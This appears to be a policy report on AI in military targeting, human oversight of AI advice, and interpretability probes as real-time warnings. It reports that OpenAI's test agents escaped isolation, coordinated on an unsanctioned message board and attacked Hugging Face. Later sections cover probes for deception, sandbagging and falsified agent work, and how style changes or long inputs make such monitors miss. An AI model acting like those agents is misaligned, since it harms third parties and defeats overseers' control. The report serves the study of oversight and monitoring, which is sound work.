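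How much AI contributed is in dispute, partly because "Maven" refers to more than one thing. Project Maven, which began at the Pentagon, uses computer vision to find possible targets in satellite images, video and radar. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, usually includes Project Maven's image recognition and helps staff choose and process targets. By the start of the war it also included Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. These figures don't show what share of the targets came from software, or what part of the work Claude did on any one of them.

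*U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that President Trump launched the attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, within hours of declaring that the federal government would stop using them. Anthropic does not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons. According to Airwars, the military used the Maven Smart System to help with targeting in Iran, which would leave the decision to strike with a person.

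A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had split the work evenly and worked without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That is longer than the two minutes in the grain depot example, but still little time to find out that a seven-year-old picture no longer matches what is there, unless the screen shows the picture's age.

Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, and that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Palantir may be right about its contract, but if the software doesn't check for stale data,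 an operator has to, and she needs to see the date and source of each entry. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether that person checked the intelligence. US targeting procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but nobody has said publicly whether it took place.

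The missing deliverables at Minab were therefore a basis that included the age of the evidence and a warning when that age passed some limit. Ordinary software can supply both. Some targeting experts hope that better-connected systems and more AI will reduce such errors. The Pentagon later unveiled an agentic AI initiative, which The Decoder describes as a step in that direction. Another model would still depend on someone having linked the analyst's note to the data the model reads.

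Newer images might not have been enough on their own. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked several models to mark military targets on satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, which show a wall between the school and the military compound next door. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials when the researchers said the images were real, and in 72% when they said the images came from a video game.

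The Vals result is weaker evidence about the strike. The researchers asked for military targets in a picture that contained a real military compound. They counted a trial as an error if the model's box covered the school, so some errors may have come from drawing the box too large. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to Reuters, so it can't have been the model in use in February. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the company told reporters the test measures image recognition, not the model's part in any real operation.

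In October, officials said the Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while the department maintained that it was still under way. Both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill would force the release of the final report.

### A strike that nobody could match to a tool

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military eventually accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence, but the letter did not describe the circumstances of his death.

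In March 2026, reporters from Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson first answered that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85," referring to the strikes Moore had described.

The statement concerns one strike and one list, though headlines reported it as a general admission that the military can't tell when it has used AI. It is still hard to reconcile with the first answer. An investigator who can't tell whether a strike was on the list of AI-assisted ones has little basis for ruling AI out, unless she has other evidence about how the military chose the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting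 technology, so "no indication" may mean only that nobody checked whether AI was used.

The person left without an answer was in the compliance officer's position two years after the event. She would have needed a record that gave each strike an identifier and linked it to the software that had proposed or confirmed the target and to the person who approved it. The military may have such a record, but it may have been out of the spokesperson's reach or too secret to discuss. Without it, being able to inspect the model would have been useless, because nobody would have known whether there was a model to inspect. The strike could also have killed Al-Rawi even if the algorithm had identified the car correctly, because he was standing near it.

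The same gap makes it hard to judge whether AI makes strikes safer. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Project Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Testing properly whether it did either would require comparing strikes that used the system with similar strikes that did not, which is impossible unless someone can tell which strikes used it.

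### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts of it, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were the likely attackers.

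The evaluation organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

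The most obvious thing missing was a warning. Agents that were not supposed to exchange messages had exchanged tens of thousands. Software could have raised an alarm at the first one, and no one would have needed to know what was happening inside the models.

METR's reported findings concern what the agents did and wrote, and they don't appear to depend on a reading of activations. The agents' messages are good evidence of what they told one another and coordinated on. They are weaker evidence for METR's conclusion about motive, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its output, and METR's wording ("seemed") allows for that. About 500 agents did not join the attack. Counting messages can't show why they behaved differently from the other 700, but a researcher with access to the weights might learn something by comparing the two groups' activations at the point where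 their behaviour diverged.

### Were the models' internals the problem?

In the three military cases, overseers first needed a source, a date or a log entry. This supports the view that agencies should fix their records before spending money on interpretability. Even an attribution graph for the ship report would require a record of the model version, prompt and documents.

The argument is weaker as a claim about causes. The chatbot in the ship case seems to have had enough information to avoid its error, or at least to express doubt, but something in the model or the software around it still produced a confident false statement. Better sourcing would have helped a person catch that error, but it would not have explained the error or made the next one less likely. The Vals tests support the same conclusion, because the models marked the school even when the photographs were recent.

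The evidence is also thinner than the number of news stories suggests. The accounts of the ship incident in Ynetnews, Hindustan Times and BOL News all come from CNN's reporting, and CNN's sources are anonymous. BOL News reports that two sources described the boarding party, while Ynetnews reports four. Much of what the public knows about AI's role at Minab also comes from unnamed officials, who are describing an inquiry they can't release. Officials who leak have their own motives, which may lead some to blame a database and others to blame the AI.

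Reported failures may also underrepresent the ones that interpretability would help with, because those can be harder to notice. Someone could check the ship's cargo against the intelligence, and everyone could see that the building in Minab was a school. But when a model summarises four hundred pages and leaves out the one paragraph that mattered, or gives a correct answer for a reason that will fail next time, the fault may go unnoticed. Suppose 100 failures occur in a year, half from bad records and half from faulty processing inside models. If 20 of the record failures become public but only 2 of the internal ones do, bad records would account for more than 90% of reported failures but only half of all failures.

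Investigators face a similar bias. They can request database entries, messages and emails, so they find faults in those records. Agencies seldom have activations to hand over, and an inspector general's staff would need help to interpret them.

A wider inquiry could reduce some of this uncertainty. Warner, Reed and Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the two cases from this year and to any others that have not become public, according to Report. That access would let investigators examine failures that journalists and their sources had not selected, though only those that somebody inside the agencies had noticed.

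## What experiments with people show about explanations

After a failure, an inquiry can find out what information people lacked, but it takes an experiment to test whether they would have used it. Researchers give two groups the same task and the same AI advice, some of it wrong, show only one group an explanation, and compare how many errors each group catches. In several large studies, explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with the AI, including when it was wrong. Explanations helped people catch errors when they made the AI's answer quick to check.

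### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Automation bias, or excessive trust in an automated system, leads to two kinds of error, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In an error of commission, a person acts on bad guidance, as the analyst behind the false ship report did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

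Most experiments on explanations concern errors of commission. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. Underreliance is a failure to accept right answers. Suppose an operator judges 100 yes-or-no claims with the help of a model that is right about 80 of them. The table gives invented results for her work without explanations and with explanations that are persuasive but hard to check.

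| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 70 | 76 |
| Right advice, rejected (underreliance) | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice, accepted (overreliance) | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong advice, rejected (error caught) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 79 |

The explanation raises her total score by one, but she catches 3 of the model's 20 errors instead of 8, so her overreliance rises from 60% to 85%. If accepting a wrong claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 130 units to 174. In a study that measured only accuracy, this explanation would appear to help slightly.

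Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows either her own judgment or the AI's, whichever she should expect to do better. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, she is sensible to follow the AI even on the rare occasion when it fails. Many researchers instead say that reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, but Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. Compliance officers should probably use Fok and Weld's standard, because they review decisions after learning the outcome. To apply it, they need to know what the operator saw and how often the system had been right about similar claims.

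### Explanations that increased agreement

In many of the early studies that seemed to show explanations helped, the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, and they would have done best by copying it every time.

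*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this advantage by using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Its 1,626 crowd workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer to the logic question. Each group had about 100 people.

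On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain over confidence scores on the other two tasks either.

The totals combined two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the logic questions. An explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's errors on those reviews and so learned to discount its advice.

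Poor explanations don't seem to account for the result. For the reviews, one of the researchers selected convincing passages by hand, and these did not significantly improve accuracy over the automatic highlights. But on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked passages rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A vendor's survey showing that users are satisfied with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it helps them catch errors.

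The automatic highlights only approximated the model's reasoning, so a defender of interpretability could argue that faithful explanations would do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested explanations that were completely faithful. They asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula that produced it. In the simplest version the formula was

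price = b + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet,

where b is a constant. Anyone who read it knew exactly how the model worked.

The formula badly overprices a small apartment with many bathrooms. The researchers showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, whose two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants who saw the formula guessed the model's predictions better than those who didn't, but they corrected its inflated price for this apartment less.

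In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the model distracted people from the apartment's unusual features. The evidence for the warning is stronger than the evidence for estimating first, because the researchers randomly assigned the warning within one experiment, while the evidence for estimating first comes from comparing separate experiments.

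The fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula. If two coefficients were enough to distract people, an operator would probably struggle with an attribution graph that has hundreds of nodes. Practice might help her, but she would also have much more to read.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes too much effort. People can work out the answer alone, check the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so they will tend to do it unless an explanation makes checking much easier or a mistake would have serious consequences for them.

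Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the software also highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance. People could solve a small maze almost as quickly as they could check the path, so the path saved them little work. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, which is not in percentage points.

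The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants read the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and relied on wrong advice as much as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That sample is very small, but the result suggests people don't follow advice they can plainly see is wrong. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

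Fok and Weld generalise this, claiming that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They compare the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border.

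One review sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all 5 cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only 3 of the other 24 cases, and in those 3 it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

Their argument also explains the results on reviews. An AI might highlight "the special effects wowed me" to support its claim that a film review is positive. The quotation is real, but the review may end by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to finish it to check the claim. Highlighting works well for a question like where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source settles it. The apartment formula showed how the model reached its price but gave people no quick way to learn the true price. The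 message about bathrooms pointed them to something they could check at a glance.

The tally calls for caution because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, and their theory may have influenced borderline decisions. They also counted a success only when people and AI together did better than either the people alone or the AI alone. An explanation could help an operator catch many errors and still fail that test if the AI alone was much better than the operator alone.

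The mazes are also an unusually favourable case because the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path. But a language model can support a false claim with a genuine quotation that doesn't prove it. Even in a maze, a path through a wall shows that the AI's route is invalid but not which exit is correct, so the person still has to solve the maze.

### Averages across hundreds of studies

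Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither showing the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

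People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice. If so, human oversight could become less effective as models improve, unless operators get better ways to check them.

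*AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

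This is the best evidence here in favour of explanations from language models, but it doesn't show that the explanations help people catch errors. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation that makes them agree with it more often will produce gains over people working alone. In the invented table above, the persuasive explanation improved the operator's score even though she missed more of the model's mistakes. The 2026 analysis was also exploratory. Experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in task or participants, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage.

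### Soldiers, professionals and tools from inside the model

Most participants in the studies of reviews, apartments and mazes were crowd workers, who had less training than an intelligence analyst and faced much smaller consequences for mistakes. The 2026 review found that crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, though the 2024 review found no significant difference. Trained operators might use explanations better, but experiments on crowd workers can't establish that.

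In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a military target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from the 9,000 adults in nine countries in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

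This is encouraging for training, but the researchers say they can't prove training caused the difference. Cadets are not yet officers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. The study also compared sources of advice, so it provides little evidence about explanations. Accurate systems may also encourage automation bias. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

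Interpretability researchers rarely run such experiments. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, but only 11% included a user study. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

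No participant in the experiments on reviews, apartments, mazes or military targets saw a probe score, a sparse autoencoder feature, an attribution graph or a plain-language readout of activations, so the evidence on how operators would use these tools is indirect. An attribution graph resembles the apartment formula because both describe how a model reached its answer, and neither shows whether the answer is true. A plain-language readout is more like the written arguments for the logic questions, but it is harder to check.

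The confidence scores that Bansal and colleagues used are a more promising precedent for probe scores. Their participants did as well with just a confidence score as with the explanations. But the researchers had first adjusted the scores for the reviews to match how often the AI was right. Without that adjustment, a probe score could mislead an operator about how much to trust an answer.

### What an operator needs to be able to check

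The experiments suggest that the basis for an output should point to something outside the model's own account that the operator can check faster than she could work out the answer, and within the time she has. Suppose the analyst with the satellite image has two minutes, and would need ten to search the whole image but only 20 seconds to inspect two outlined silos. The outlines then meet both time requirements. An explanation that took five minutes to check would be faster than searching the image, but she couldn't finish checking it in time.

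She also needs to see when the evidence is wrong, as people in the maze study could see when a path crossed a wall. A citation should open the original document at the relevant line, because a summary written by the same model could repeat its mistake.

Evidence for one answer may not rule out another. The outlines let the analyst confirm that there are silos, but a cement works also has silos. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem, in which people must find the nearest of three valid exits from a maze. They predict that showing the route to one exit won't help much, but showing the shortest route to each will, because people can compare them. For the compound, the screen could show the evidence for "grain depot" next to the evidence for "cement works". This would need testing, since Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from highlighting evidence for both answers.

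Software could also require the operator to record her own judgement before it shows the model's. The third apartment experiment gives some support for this, but the extra step takes time and may make her reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of measures that forced people to think, such as making them wait for the explanation. These measures reduced people's acceptance of both wrong and right advice, and people performed best in the conditions they liked least.

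Interpretability could help operators even if they never see its usual outputs. If a tool found that the model had relied on the satellite image's caption, the screen could highlight the caption, and the analyst could check the place name against a map. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, because a checkable reason is useful even if the model didn't use it. But in this case a faithful account would direct the analyst to the evidence most likely to have misled the model. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases, and accept that explanations of a model's reasoning may be more useful for debugging and audits. A compliance officer with several weeks could therefore have good reason to want an account that would be useless to the analyst.

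An agency could test a proposed explanation before buying it. Operators would judge real examples under a realistic time limit, some with the explanation and some with only the model's answer and confidence. The agency would report overreliance and underreliance separately, along with the time taken. It would have to include known errors on purpose, because a random sample of an accurate model's outputs contains few mistakes. If a model is right 98% of the time, the agency would need about 2,500 randomly chosen outputs to see how operators handle 50 mistakes.

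Some outputs will fail the standard no matter how well a designer presents them. If a report makes twelve claims and each takes 30 seconds to check, an operator with two minutes can check four. She also can't use citations to find what a long summary left out. In such cases she has to rely on the system's past performance, or on a signal of which outputs to doubt.

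## How well signals from inside a model can warn in real time

A warning that an output may be wrong helps an operator only if it arrives before she has to decide. Among interpretability tools, probes come closest to this, because software can compute their scores while the model is still writing. Google already runs probes on Gemini, its family of frontier models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that could flag made-up claims for an analyst are less accurate, and any probe can fail on inputs that differ from its training examples.

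### From an activation to a flag

A linear probe takes the activation h at one token and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

To get w·h, software multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w and adds up the products. It then adds b, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a score, p. Suppose h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training had produced w = (1.2, 0.4, −1) and b = 0.1. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, and p would be 0.83. Software flags a token when p is above a threshold, so it would flag this one at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

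Lowering a probe's threshold raises both its true positive rate, the share of bad outputs it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of good outputs it flags by mistake. Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots one rate against the other at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

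The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced h. For an activation of 8,000 numbers, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can double the cost of running the system. The paper's best probes performed about as well as language models at the same task for less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

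### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. A probe that catches 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will, on average, catch 9.5 of the 10 bad outputs and flag about 100 of the 9,990 good ones, so fewer than one in ten alarms will be correct. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking a day's alarms will take more than three and a half hours.

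Let π be the share of outputs that are bad, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is then

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For half the alarms to be right, f has to fall to 0.001 × 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.095%. At that rate, the probe can wrongly flag only about one good output in 1,050, while still catching 95% of the bad ones. The last row of the table shows that the rate of bad outputs matters just as much.

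| Bad outputs per 10,000 | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.095% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 95% | 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |

Even the probe in the first row could be useful. A compliance officer could find nearly all of the day's bad outputs by reviewing the 109 it flagged instead of all 10,000. But an operator who gets 11 or 12 alerts for each real problem may well stop reading them.

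A catch rate of 95% at 1% false alarms is also optimistic. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether probes can detect AI agents that falsify their work under pressure. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which a Gemini agent had falsified something. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept, so a buyer should ask for the catch rate at the false alarm rate she can tolerate.

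She should also ask whether the rates apply to each turn or to a whole task. *AgentDecept* reports its false alarm rate per turn, but an agent may take many turns to finish a task. If a probe wrongly flags 2% of turns and its errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 20 turns has a 33% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

### Invented names, dates and citations

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag entities that a model has invented, such as names, dates and citations. This is the closest thing to the warning an analyst needs. The researchers had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labelled each entity as supported or not. The probe read activations from close to the model's last layer. Each entity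 received the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error may affect only part of an entity, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

Their two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, open models from 2024 that are much weaker than today's frontier models. The table gives results for the larger one. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times, so it needs no activations. For the last column, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

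| Test: AUROC, and share of errors caught at 10% false alarms | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The probes clearly outperformed repeated sampling and did not need the extra runs. They also transferred to medical answers and mathematics, which were not in their training data. The LoRA version usually caught more errors, but its adapters, unlike a linear probe, can change the model's answers, so an agency would need to evaluate the altered model again.

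Even so, Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a page with 40 correct names and dates would have about four false highlights, and more than a quarter of invented names and dates would go unmarked. In another experiment, software made the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The researchers could reduce false answers meaningfully only by losing about half of the correct ones.

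Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors.

The probes also have gaps that matter for intelligence work. Obeso and colleagues targeted invented entities, but many errors falsely connect real ones. If the chatbot in the Chinese ship case made this kind of error, there was no invented name to flag. The researchers also did not target answers that contradict a document the user supplied, a common risk when an analyst asks for a summary.

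Results on that second kind of error are mixed. Both of the following studies use RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied material. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.543 to 0.574 for linear probes that identified individual hallucinated tokens. A method that used 33 measurements from outside the model reached 0.770 to 0.833, and adding activations made it less accurate. The models were small and dated from 2023. The researchers also tested all 32 layers of one model in case they had picked the wrong ones, and the probes still performed worse. They note that other work has reached about 0.87 when judging whole answers. An analyst may therefore be able to use a probe to detect that a summary contains an error, but not to locate the error.

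*Grounding Probes* (2026) instead has a second model, the "observer", read the finished answer, and applies the probe to the observer's activations. The probe's score for detecting hallucinations was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when the researchers scored each task separately and averaged the results. The second figure is fairer because some tasks produce more hallucinations than others. This could be important for agencies that use frontier models, because they could read an open observer's activations without access to the main model's weights.

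The observer's success also makes it less clear what such probes detect. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when it judged another model's text. If the probe were detecting uncertainty inside the model that wrote the answer, it should do much worse on another model's activations. It may instead be recognising the kind of statement that tends to be false. An operator could still use its warnings, but they would be less likely to catch a false statement that looks like an ordinary true one.

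### Deception is a different target from error

Other probes are meant to detect deception, in which a model asserts something it internally represents as false. Under the definition in *Telling FIBS* (2026), even a true statement can count as a knowing falsehood, presumably because the model may be wrong about the facts. No public evidence suggests that the chatbot in the ship case was lying, so even a perfect lie detector might not have flagged it.

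*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four datasets from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One covers role-play, two cover insider trading, and one covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The 2026 study trains probes on the role-play responses and tests them on the other three datasets, which is sensible because nobody can collect examples of every lie in advance. But another model, GPT-4o, labelled the responses, and the researchers removed those labelled ambiguous. Operators can't remove ambiguous responses in practice, so a probe will probably do worse in the field than in a test like this.

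*Telling FIBS* makes the strongest recent case for deception probes. It trains a more complex probe, which combines activations from many layers and token positions, on what it calls the most diverse set of falsehoods to date. The paper reports that this probe was highly effective on models that lied about a hidden goal, a setting in which another study had found probes ineffective. It also acknowledges that direct comparisons between probes and monitors that read only the text have given mixed results.

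Several other findings from 2026 are less encouraging. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work by Kumar in which a change in writing style alone reduced probes to chance performance on a model with 27 billion parameters. Training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. In another study the paper cites, a new context rotated and rescaled the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. A probe with fixed weights kept measuring along the old direction and missed the information that was still there. People or models with a reason to avoid detection can also make any of these probes less reliable.

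### What happened when inputs grew longer

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the clearest example of a probe failing on new inputs. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but many real users paste in whole code repositories, so they also tested prompts with an attack request inside a very large amount of ordinary code. Their ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

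| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens (one version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

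The linear probe failed because it averages over every token. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores +5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 300 tokens the average is +1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1, the score of a prompt with no harmful tokens. Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but a very long prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident, and one such probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. It handled long prompts well even though it was trained only on short ones. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

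The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. It flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Such questions would be the normal workload of a military unit that defends networks, so the unit's false alarm rate could be nearly ten times the rate a developer measures on general traffic.

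Changes of subject or length cause similar problems. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), researchers trained detectors in each of six fields of knowledge and tested them in all six, using five small open models. The detectors consistently did worse outside the field they were trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that, on long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than probes trained on long answers. The longest test input in *Grounding Probes* was around 2,700 tokens, a few pages of text, and the paper makes no claims about specialised fields or languages other than English. None of these results shows how a probe would perform on a four-hundred-page intelligence file.

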